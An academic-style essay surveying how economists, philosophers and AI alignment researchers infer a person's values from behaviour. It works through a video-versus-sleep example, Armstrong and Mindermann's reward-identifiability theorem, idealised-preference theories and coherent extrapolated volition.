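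To rank video against sleep, the analyst has to set some choices aside and treat the rest as welfare-relevant. Sleep ranks first if the analyst drops the 11 p.m. choices, and video ranks first if the week-ahead choices are dropped instead. Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for each ranking. A week ahead, the person is at a safe distance from temptation, but perhaps people can appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write. They suggest that an analyst might drop choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people, but showing that a situation does this would take evidence beyond the choices themselves.

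### The objection that there is no rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that attempts to correct people's choices rely on a strange picture of a person, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences lives inside a psychological shell. The shell causes temptation, inattention and bias, while the inner agent has the authority to say what is good for the person. Behavioural economists have studied the shell in detail, but they assume that the inner agent is rational without explaining how it forms its preferences.

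If there is no such agent, removing someone's errors may not leave a consistent preference behind. Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug first and then decided whether to sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack to receive a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy in the late afternoon than just after lunch. The time at which they chose shouldn't have mattered, but that doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the right choice.

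Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who is more likely to take the cream cake when it is prominently displayed. They ask whether the cake's position would stop affecting his choice if he acquired Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all the published information in the world. It isn't clear why it would, since none of these determines how much a person should want cake.

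Some choices are plainly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has made one if it buys the same energy from a more expensive supplier. Price ranks the two suppliers regardless of the household's state of mind, but there is no similar ranking of cream cake and fruit, or of video and sleep.

The objection applies most directly to methods that estimate a bias and then subtract it. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. An analyst uses the patient's earlier answers to a survey about medical risks to estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, then replaces those distortions with the values that expected utility theory requires. Setting β to 1 in the video example is the same kind of correction. The corrected model predicts that the person would choose sleep 77% of the time, although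 the real person does so 20% of the time at night and 65% when choosing a week ahead. The model is the only evidence for the 77% figure, since no one has observed the person choosing sleep at that rate.

The smoker is a better case for modelling mistakes, because the smoker regrets smoking and wants to stop. So the smoker, too, considers the choices modelled as mistakes to be mistaken. But this support comes from the smoker's own judgement, and it is missing when someone stays up late without regret.

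Sugden developed the criticism in his book *The Community of Advantage*, which proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) responds to the criticisms and points out limitations of his alternative. Bernheim and Rangel can directly answer the charge of inventing an inner agent, because their framework defines welfare by choice, without any claim about underlying preferences. They write that choices arguably give guidance "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Thoma (2020) considers Sugden's critique powerful against most attempts to correct people's choices, but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can be defended against it if economists rethink what their measures of welfare are for.

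This answer works as long as the analyst counts every choice, but then video and sleep remain unranked. Infante and colleagues argue that once an analyst deletes suspect choices, the framework purifies preferences much as the others do. That seems too strong for some deletions. An analyst who discards a purchase because the shopper misread the price needs to claim only that the shopper was misinformed, not that the shopper consistently ranks everything in the shop. A late night is harder to discard on those grounds if the person knows how tired they will be the next day and stays up anyway.

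## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An economist who corrects someone's choices for present bias has already decided that the impatient choices are the mistaken ones. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses a thought experiment to test whether enough data would make that decision unnecessary. He imagines a computer with unlimited power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, in other words the person's complete policy. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" problem because it removes practical obstacles such as missing data and slow computers, but he considers it wide open.

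The table makes prediction trivial, but Christiano writes that perfect accuracy leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, the machine must depart from the table in some situations, and it needs an error model to determine which ones. All the improvement over imitation therefore comes from the error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

A model in which the late nights are mistakes and one in which the early nights are mistakes can predict exactly the same behaviour, so researchers can't choose between them by the usual test of which predicts the data best. Christiano also doubts that brain science would settle the matter. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which people don't want a machine to pursue for them. Cognitive scientists might also conclude that the question isn't well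 defined.

### A rival account of the late nights

In the present-bias model, sleep is better by 1.2, and the person tends to choose video in the evening because they give too little weight to the next morning. A model in which video is better by 1.4 produces the same choice frequencies. At 11 p.m. nothing distorts the choice, and the person picks video 80% of the time. When planning a week ahead, the person likes to seem disciplined, which adds 2.0 in favour of sleep, so sleep leads by 0.6 and the person picks it 65% of the time. In this second model the week-ahead answers are the mistakes, and a machine acting on the person's values would play the video.

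An analyst can produce any number of such accounts, because the observed gap at each time is the true gap plus a distortion. The analyst can assume any true gap and choose the distortions that produce the observed one. In this table, positive numbers favour video and negative numbers favour sleep.

| True gap | Distortion at 11 p.m. | Distortion a week ahead | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | +2.6 | +0.6 | The person undervalues anything that comes later |
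| −0.6 | +2.0 | 0 | The person is tempted at night and thinks clearly a week ahead |
| +1.4 | 0 | −2.0 | The person likes to seem disciplined when planning |
| +10 | −8.6 | −10.6 | The person adores video, but something holds them back at both times |

Every row gives an observed gap of 1.4 for video at 11 p.m. and 0.6 for sleep a week ahead.

More observations can make one account more believable. Suppose the analyst asks for the week-ahead choice in private, and the person now picks video. Most people would take this as evidence that the person had wanted to seem disciplined. But a defender of the present-bias account could say that people only think about the next morning when they have to answer to somebody, so the private choices are the careless ones. That explanation also fits the data, but it sounds strained because most people already have views about how an audience affects behaviour.

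### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. Their proof uses three definitions:

- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1.
- A planner, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy. It represents everything that connects what a person wants to what they do, including all their biases.
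- A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair for a policy π if the planner turns that reward into that policy, so that p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly. For simplicity, they also assume that the policy picks one action in each situation. But a situation can include the person's whole history, and the results also cover behaviour that looks random.

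Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function, including one under which the person hates everything they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person.

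| Planner | Reward function | What a machine does if it maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 for everything | Anything, since every outcome scores the same |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copies the person |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Avoids whatever the person would do |

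The greedy pair fits the person's behaviour because its reward gives the highest score in each situation to the action the person takes, and its planner picks the highest-scoring action. The anti-greedy pair reverses both signs, so its reward gives that action the lowest score and its planner picks the lowest-scoring action. If a person watches video at 11 p.m. but chooses sleep when deciding a week ahead, a machine that maximises the anti-greedy pair's reward will turn off the screen at 11 p.m. and schedule video when the person asks in advance for sleep.

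A cautious machine might look for a course of action that does reasonably well whatever the person wants. The standard measure of its shortfall is regret, the best total reward it could have obtained minus the total it did obtain. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any course of action, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

M is the gap between the best and worst possible results under the reward function that makes this gap widest. If the machine falls short of the best result by x, it is M − x above the worst. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst result the best, so the machine then falls short of the best by M − x. Either x or M − x must be at least half of M, so the machine falls short by at least that much under one of the two reward functions, and the person's behaviour is compatible with both.

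When a machine chooses once between video and sleep, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs if it picks an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A machine that always plays the video can have a regret of 2. One that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever option is better, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

### How this differs from the usual ambiguity

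Even when people are perfectly rational, their behaviour doesn't identify a unique reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result that behaviour identifies rewards only up to a "potential", a reward the person gains on arriving in a situation and gives back on leaving. Adding a potential doesn't change which action is best. As described earlier, watching the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment can remove this ambiguity.

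Observing a person in a second environment doesn't remove the ambiguity between planners and rewards, because every reward function is compatible with the person's complete policy, which covers what they would do in every environment.

A successful fit doesn't show that a model has separated a person's values from their mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If the model is wrong about how the person makes decisions, it still produces a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

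The earlier example of someone who splits a prize out of guilt showed a related limit that doesn't involve mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that this limit remains even with unlimited data on a perfectly rational person. In their deliberately extreme example, someone would be happiest if an early, painful death were unavoidable, but always chooses cake over death and always chooses to keep cake available. The person's choices never reveal this preference, and Kőszegi and Rabin recommend using common sense to dismiss it.

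### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Absurd explanations can fit the data in any science, and scientists usually deal with them by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem here. They measure the simplicity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

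1. A program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that produces the policy can also produce each degenerate pair with a little extra code. For the indifferent pair, it only has to add "ignore the reward" and a reward of zero.
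3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any compatible pair gives another compatible pair of almost the same length. A sensible account of what someone wants is therefore about as simple as an account on which they want the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones, because a sensible planner would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods. The planner would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with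 the order of questions, so these judgements contain information that isn't in the policy. They can't prove the conjecture because they have no formal definition of a "sensible" pair, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

This is the weakest part of the argument. If people's behaviour comes from something like wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might include both, and the sensible pair would then be as short as any. The four steps are consistent with this. But the degenerate and reversed pairs would still be only slightly longer, so the choice would depend on a small difference in length. In the usual formal version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight. If the difference in length could be trusted, ten bits would favour the sensible pair by about a thousand to one.

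Program length depends on the programming language. An analyst could choose a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, and a preference for simplicity would then select that pair, but only because the analyst had built the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can carry out basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing their signs. Most standard languages seem to qualify, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

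Engineers often describe a system as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, and the two descriptions are about equally long. But a machine that treats the cost as a reward and maximises it will pursue the opposite of the system's goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several repairs:

- Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which never looks at the reward and so runs about as fast as the policy.
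- Requiring only the reward to be simple favours a reward of zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one.
- Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an analyst can get round this by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* suggests why simplicity works better for choosing scientific theories than for inferring preferences. People can judge a scientific theory by its predictions, but they attribute preferences to someone in order to satisfy those preferences. That requires dividing the person's behaviour into values and mistakes, which prediction alone does not.

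### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. They call the missing premise a normative assumption. It specifies something about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and it can't come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

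In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin show that a modest assumption can let an observer identify a mistake from someone's choices. They imagine a person choosing between two bets on a coin. One pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the other pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. The person prefers the first bet before seeing any flips, but switches to the second after seeing three heads in a row. If a dollar is worth the same to them however the coin lands, they must believe that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

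Knowing about this mistake helps interpret the person's other choices. After three heads, the person also prefers a gamble that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. Since they expect tails, they must like oranges more than apples. Without the assumption about dollars, an analyst could say that the person has made no mistake and simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. That explanation fits every choice, though hardly anyone would find it convincing.

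Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that people make mistakes at first but learn from experience, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. What an observer can infer depends on the exact form of the assumption:

- If the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can do nearly as well as the viewer by copying their latest choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better one option is than another.
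- If the viewer's choices follow the logit rule and their estimates of the rewards approach the true ones, the observer can also work out how much better each option is from how often they choose it. This requires knowing how random the choices are.

Either version implies that someone who has stayed up late for ten years has learned what is best for them. An observer who thinks the person is stuck in a bad habit would reject that assumption, and ten more years of late nights wouldn't settle the disagreement.

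Other normative assumptions are so familiar that people rarely state them. One example, from Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Other assumptions specify how to resolve a person's conflicts, for instance by giving moral values priority over tastes. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to the labels people attach to training data, and think a full list would be too complex to write by hand.

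### People often agree about mistakes

People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. A machine could, in principle, use the same assumptions.

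Readers debated how many assumptions are needed to separate values from mistakes in the discussion beneath Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. One reader described picking up a kitchen knife and using it to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. The reader argued that if people are at least somewhat good at getting what they want, this observation counts against the anti-greedy pair, and a few more such tests might remove most of the dangerous alternatives. Armstrong replied that a vast number of reward functions would remain, and that adding enough assumptions to exclude them all would amount to writing out the person's values by hand. Another participant warned that even assuming people do better than chance could go wrong. If people's actions were unknowingly making a disaster more likely than random behaviour would, a machine might infer that they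 wanted the disaster.

A machine doesn't have to find one exact reward function, provided that all those it can't exclude lead to acceptable outcomes. Neither side showed whether a short list of assumptions would achieve this. People agree most readily on cases like the knife, where a machine hardly needs help, and less on whether someone should have gone to bed. Even when observers agree, the person concerned may not, although Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) found that many people revised choices that conflicted with rules they had endorsed.

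### Looking at how people think

Two people can do the same thing for opposite reasons, and information about how they reached the decision may show which reason each had. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She might be calling because she wants to win the money, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

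If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could read her code to see which of two versions she was. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The first seems to want money and the second to want Bob. But this interpretation depends on knowing that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. For a human, the analyst would have to work out what patterns of brain activity represent.

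Knowing an agent's entire program may not be enough to determine what the agent wants. Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a different button. The switch might have overridden the agent's wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It might have freed the agent from an annoying obligation that kept it from pressing the button it preferred. Or it might have changed which button the agent enjoys pressing. The agent's program is fully known and is consistent with all three explanations.

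Evidence about what the person was thinking would still help explain the late nights. If they imagine what a partner will think when deciding a week ahead, that supports the account that they like to seem disciplined. However, that account also treats the wish to seem disciplined as a distortion. Many people care about being disciplined, or about how a partner sees them, and might object to a machine that removed those concerns from their values.

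### Narrow tasks

Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough for narrow tasks in which people behave roughly rationally, such as driving to a destination. A route planner can treat an occasional wrong turn as noise because hardly anyone values wrong turns. He doubts the same approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where the consequences spread well beyond the task.

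This reply covers many useful systems, but it is hard to decide which tasks are narrow. Choosing the next episode of a series seems narrow, and a viewer's past choices are probably a good guide to which episode they would enjoy. But whether to start another episode at 11 p.m. also affects the viewer's sleep, work and mood. A developer who leaves out those effects assumes that they don't matter, or that the viewer has already taken proper account of them.

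### The answers already in the policy

A complete policy includes a person's reflective answers, so someone with Christiano's table could look up what the person would say about their late nights after thinking them over. Behaviour, in this broad sense, therefore contains information about what people would endorse on reflection, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not imply otherwise.

But the table also contains what the person would say when drunk, when exhausted or after an hour with a persuasive salesperson. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a policy covers situations in which someone manipulates or coerces the person. The table doesn't show which of these answers to act on. Giving priority to the calm, informed answer is a normative assumption, though an attractive one.

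A participant in the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. A machine would first learn how people want to work out their values, for instance by talking to others in a safe and supportive environment. It would then learn their values only from possible future lives in which they had worked them out that way. The essay's author objected that people could also be mistaken about how they want their lives to go. For example, they might say that they don't want an AI to influence their values when they would have been better off hearing its arguments. The participant agreed that they were almost certainly mistaken about some of what they wanted, and the author thought the method might still come close enough to produce a very good future.

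This approach needs a normative assumption, as does every method that goes beyond imitation. Its advantage is that the person judges whether the late nights were a mistake, rather than an economist with a theory of temptation. If success means that people would accept the outcome on reflection, and someone specifies what counts as reflection, then whether a person would accept it is a factual question. The complete policy contains the answer, and the analyst doesn't have to divide the person's behaviour into a planner and a reward.

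No real system has a table of what a person would choose in every situation, including after reflection. A video service may have thousands of records of what someone chose at 11 p.m. and none of what they would say about those choices after a long, well-informed conversation. Even a utility function that fits all those records exactly gives only a guess at what they would say.

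## The view that the target is what people would want if better informed

What people actually want can be a poor guide to what would benefit them, as *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) shows with two examples. Someone may desperately want to marry a high-school sweetheart without knowing that the two of them are incompatible. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple because they have never tasted it, although they would love it. Many philosophers have concluded that a person's good depends on their idealised preferences, meaning what they would want under improved conditions such as full information and clear thinking. Sobel credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring the idea. According to Mill's test, if someone who fully knows two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for their well-being.

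A machine with this target has to predict what people would want in conditions most of them have never experienced. Someone also has to decide which conditions count as improved, and philosophers disagree about this.

### Four accounts of the improved conditions

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), resembles therapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the available facts that bear on a desire, without anyone praising or blaming them for it. Brandt called a desire rational if it survives this process. The test is appealing because it uses only facts and repetition, so nobody has to decide in advance which desires are good. But vivid facts can also remove a harmless desire. Someone who dwells on how sausages are made may lose their taste for them even if they had no false beliefs about sausages.

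In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet. Both depend on the thing, on how the person is made and on the surroundings. A person's present wants are therefore real facts about them, but they often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought, as people discover in hindsight. For this reason, in an essay first published in 1986, Railton bases a person's good on what a better-informed adviser would want.

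The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the definition, which involves an actual person, A, and an idealized version of that person, A+. A+ has full information about A's mind, body, history and circumstances, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to reach a goal. A's good depends on what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's actual situation, not on what A+ wants for himself.

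The video example shows why the adviser and the person advised must be separate. Suppose the person is halfway through a thriller at 11 p.m. A+ already knows the ending and so has no wish to watch it, but that doesn't make watching it a waste of time for someone who doesn't. A+ also always carries out sensible plans and so has no use for a lock that turns off the screen at eleven, but the actual person may need one badly. If the person copied A+, they would skip the rest of the thriller and not buy the lock, for reasons that don't apply to them. A+ can still advise them to finish the thriller tonight and buy the lock tomorrow.

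This separation avoids what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. The fallacy is to define something by what would hold under imaginary conditions when those conditions would change the thing itself.

David Lewis held in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that to value something is to want to want it. Something is a value if people would be disposed to value it after imagining, as fully as they can, what it would be like. A person who craves another video but wishes they didn't crave it doesn't value the video. As Sobel notes, Michael Smith objected in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that theories which base reasons on a person's desires can't explain why a desire about desires should override a stronger ordinary desire. If the craving is stronger than the wish to be rid of it, Lewis needs a further reason to favour the wish.

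On Smith's own account, people have reason to do what a fully rational version of themselves would want them to in their actual circumstances. Full rationality includes true beliefs and a set of desires that fit together under general principles. Smith also thought that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they wouldn't, his account implies that there are no such reasons, which makes it riskier than the others.

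### Coherent extrapolated volition

These philosophers were explaining what is good for a person or what a person has reason to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar idea as the goal of an extremely powerful AI that acts for all of humanity. In the essay's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

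The AI would extrapolate what people would want if four things were different:

- They knew more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better.
- They were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, his volition doesn't include the killing.
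- They had "grown up farther together", so that the AI predicts people who have argued with and learned from one another instead of thinking alone in a padded cell.

The AI would also track how far it could trust each extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, as with someone who would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. It is short if they would readily agree on hearing the result, and long if they would find it incomprehensible.

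The AI gives a wish more weight when more people share it, but also when it is strong and clear, so a strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

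Where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't made yet, the AI leaves the options open and waits. If spread and muddle make the whole extrapolation too chaotic, the AI asks a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down rather than guess. Arbital's later description, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a simple example of partial agreement. Nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave pizza toppings alone.

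One person's wishes can also be inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so that no utility function fits. Arbital suggests working out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depends heavily on how the problem is explained, the AI could fall back on what they would pick if offered all three, on what they would enjoy most, or on letting them choose their own toppings.

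The outcome depends heavily on how the AI combines people's wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that the parties bargain, and that one of them take charge at random if they don't agree. A 2023 addition to Arbital reports Thomas Cederborg's objection. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the best outcome is worth 1, hell −100 and nothing at all 0, a random choice of ruler is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%. They would do slightly better to hand over every resource in exchange for being left alone. The addition gives this as sufficient reason not to use a random choice of ruler as the starting point for bargaining.

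Yudkowsky changed his mind partway through the 2004 essay and came to see the rules about how much agreement an action needs as guesses about what would make a pleasant world. The main purpose of the first extrapolation is to find out what procedure people would want, and they might want to replace the whole scheme. This is why the essay starts from humanity as a whole. If the AI began by granting each individual's extrapolated wishes separately, nobody could later correct the rules for how those individuals interact.

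Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, nobody should claim to follow another person's volition once that person has heard the argument and still disagrees. People are too bad at predicting what others would want, and too fond of interfering. But in the essay he doesn't extend this rule to a machine that could grant someone a catastrophic wish, and he doubts that people in the present should have a veto over the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some who wanted to abolish slavery. So people might reject an outcome after an ordinary explanation even if they would accept it after a long extrapolation. He considers letting a "Last Judge" inspect the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but leaves open whether this would be necessary.

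### Indirect normativity

Phrases such as "more the people we wished we were" are far too imprecise to write as a computer program. Indirect normativity, Bostrom's term, means defining a machine's goal as the output of a specified process of deliberation instead of writing the goal down directly. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) aimed to specify such a goal precisely, and judged the result "not terrible" but inadequate as a solution to the problem of controlling AI.

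A short version appears in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, which defines the utility of a possible world w for the person writing the definition:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The machine then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given its uncertainty about what the reflection would conclude. In the 2012 version, the reflection is a long computation that includes a simulated person with time to think and vast computing power, and it outputs a number. The machine doesn't have to run this computation, only reason about its likely result, much as someone can be confident, without waiting for a friend to think it over, that the friend wouldn't approve of burning down their house.

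The essay also considers having people judge actions instead of worlds when they reflect. A world is so vast that people might have to become very different from who they are today to assess it. An action is more familiar, although judging it still requires understanding its consequences. The people reflecting only have to be as wise as the machine, because a hidden benefit can't guide the machine if it can't foresee that people would approve of it.

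A simulated person in such strange surroundings might reach conclusions that real people wouldn't share. Christiano later preferred to rely on predictions about people who live in the real world under an AI's protection and say what they want their own future to look like. But someone who is happy with their life might not report that it rests on an early mistake if reporting it would lead the AI to bring about a different future without them in it.

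Both proposals leave the content of the goal to be discovered. The designers' values still influence the goal through their description of the process, which specifies who deliberates, for how long, with what help and under what protections.

### How idealised preferences relate to fitted functions

A fitted utility function summarises the choices a person made in the observed situations. An idealised account depends on what that person would choose if better informed, or what their better-informed self would want them to choose. The recorded choices don't determine this, so the analyst has to predict it.

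Behaviour is evidence of what people would want if better informed. If someone goes to bed earlier in the weeks after a run of terrible mornings, this suggests what they would want if they had the effects of a late night clearly in mind. Railton argues more generally that people learn when their plans succeed or fail in ways they didn't expect. A fitted utility function that averages over the weeks before and after those mornings loses this information, because it doesn't show how the person's choices changed as they learned.

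Some alterations are experiences that the real person could have, such as reading about sleep or taking a week to think, and Christiano's table of the person's complete policy includes what they would say afterwards. But the table only describes how the person's actual brain responds to its experiences, so it has no entry for A+, whose powers of imagination are unlimited. Even the complete policy is therefore only evidence about A+.

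Prediction isn't the only difficulty. Suppose an analyst measures how the person chooses for tonight in three conditions.

| Condition | Chooses video | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| At 11 p.m., with no help | 80% | 1.39 for video |
| At 11 p.m., after a vivid account of tomorrow morning | 55% | 0.20 for video |
| Well rested, after the same account | 30% | 0.85 for sleep |

A utility function can fit each row exactly, and the analyst no longer has to predict anything. But no further measurement would show which row describes the improved conditions. Someone who cares only about information would pick the second row and rank video first, while someone who thinks that tired people reason badly would pick the third and rank sleep first. Choosing which alteration counts as an improvement requires a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observation alone can't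 supply one.

### Video or sleep under each account

| Account | What decides between video and sleep |
|---|---|
| Brandt | Whether the desire for another hour survives repeated, vivid thought about the facts |
| Railton | What A+ would want the tired person on the sofa to want |
| Lewis | Whether the person would want to want the video after fully imagining the evening and the morning |
| Smith | What a fully rational version would want the person to do, given their tiredness and habits |
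| Yudkowsky | Whether people's extrapolated wishes agree on anything about such evenings |
| Christiano | How good the specified deliberation would judge the outcome of each choice to be |

Under the first four accounts, the answer depends on more facts about the person. If a parent's only quiet hour comes after eleven, A+ might well want them to watch. If someone keeps watching because the next episode starts automatically, and remembers nothing of it a day later, A+ would more likely want them to sleep.

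An AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition would probably not interfere with how someone spends an evening. Yudkowsky suggests that a good outcome would involve a small set of universal background rules, without an AI that optimises every detail of people's lives. People's extrapolated wishes might all rule out deception about the effects of lost sleep but still differ on bedtimes.

Even if a person's better-informed self would favour sleep, that wouldn't entitle a machine to turn off the screen. The better-informed self might want the person to go to bed but also want no one to make them. An analyst who asks only which option the better-informed self would choose will miss the second preference.

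### Why idealise at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argued that these accounts undermine themselves. As Sobel sets out the argument, people who want to know the time have good reason to check the batteries in their watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a better watch tracks it more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, it isn't clear why anyone should correct those desires first. If the correction helps people find out what is good for them, then something other than their desires seems to make it good.

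The blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005) raises the same difficulty by asking whether something is in a person's interests because their idealised self would choose it, or whether their idealised self would choose it because it is in their interests.

One answer Enoch considered is that idealised desires give more plausible results than actual ones. He replied that many theories could be built to give plausible results, so a good theory needs some further reason in its favour. Another answer, from Lewis, is that people already idealise in ordinary life, for instance when they try to imagine an option more fully before deciding whether it would be good for them. Enoch thought this habit fits better with a belief in independent facts about value, even if the belief is false. A philosopher could instead admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealised desires as an improved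 replacement. Enoch conceded that his argument doesn't defeat this version, and Sobel points out that many leading defenders, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, had presented their views in roughly this way.

Sobel also gives a reason for idealising that Enoch had overlooked. Information lets people respond to what an option would really be like rather than to a false picture of it. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream might have them clean their palate between flavours and taste each one when equally hungry. The testers can design this test without knowing or caring which flavour will win, and without believing that one is best apart from the person's tastes. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot. Correcting this mistake doesn't impose a new value on Alfred, because what he cared about was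 a puppy that could be happy.

This reply works well for information, but it doesn't obviously justify the other alterations. Cleaning someone's palate leaves their tastes as they were, while making someone kinder or more self-controlled may change what they like. Yudkowsky can answer that people wish to be kinder, and Railton observes that people who doubt their own desires usually feel that they know too little or aren't thinking clearly. In both cases the person supplies the reason for the correction. The case for idealising beyond information is therefore weak for someone who stays up late, knows the facts and has no wish to be different.

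Enoch's challenge matters less to someone designing a machine than to someone explaining what value is, because a designer can use informed preferences whether they make an outcome good or merely indicate that it is. But which of these is true affects how to choose the conditions under which preferences count as informed. If informed preferences only indicate what is good, the designer should look for the conditions that make them most reliable, and needs an independent way to check. If they determine what is good, there is nothing to check them against, and the conditions need a justification like Sobel's.

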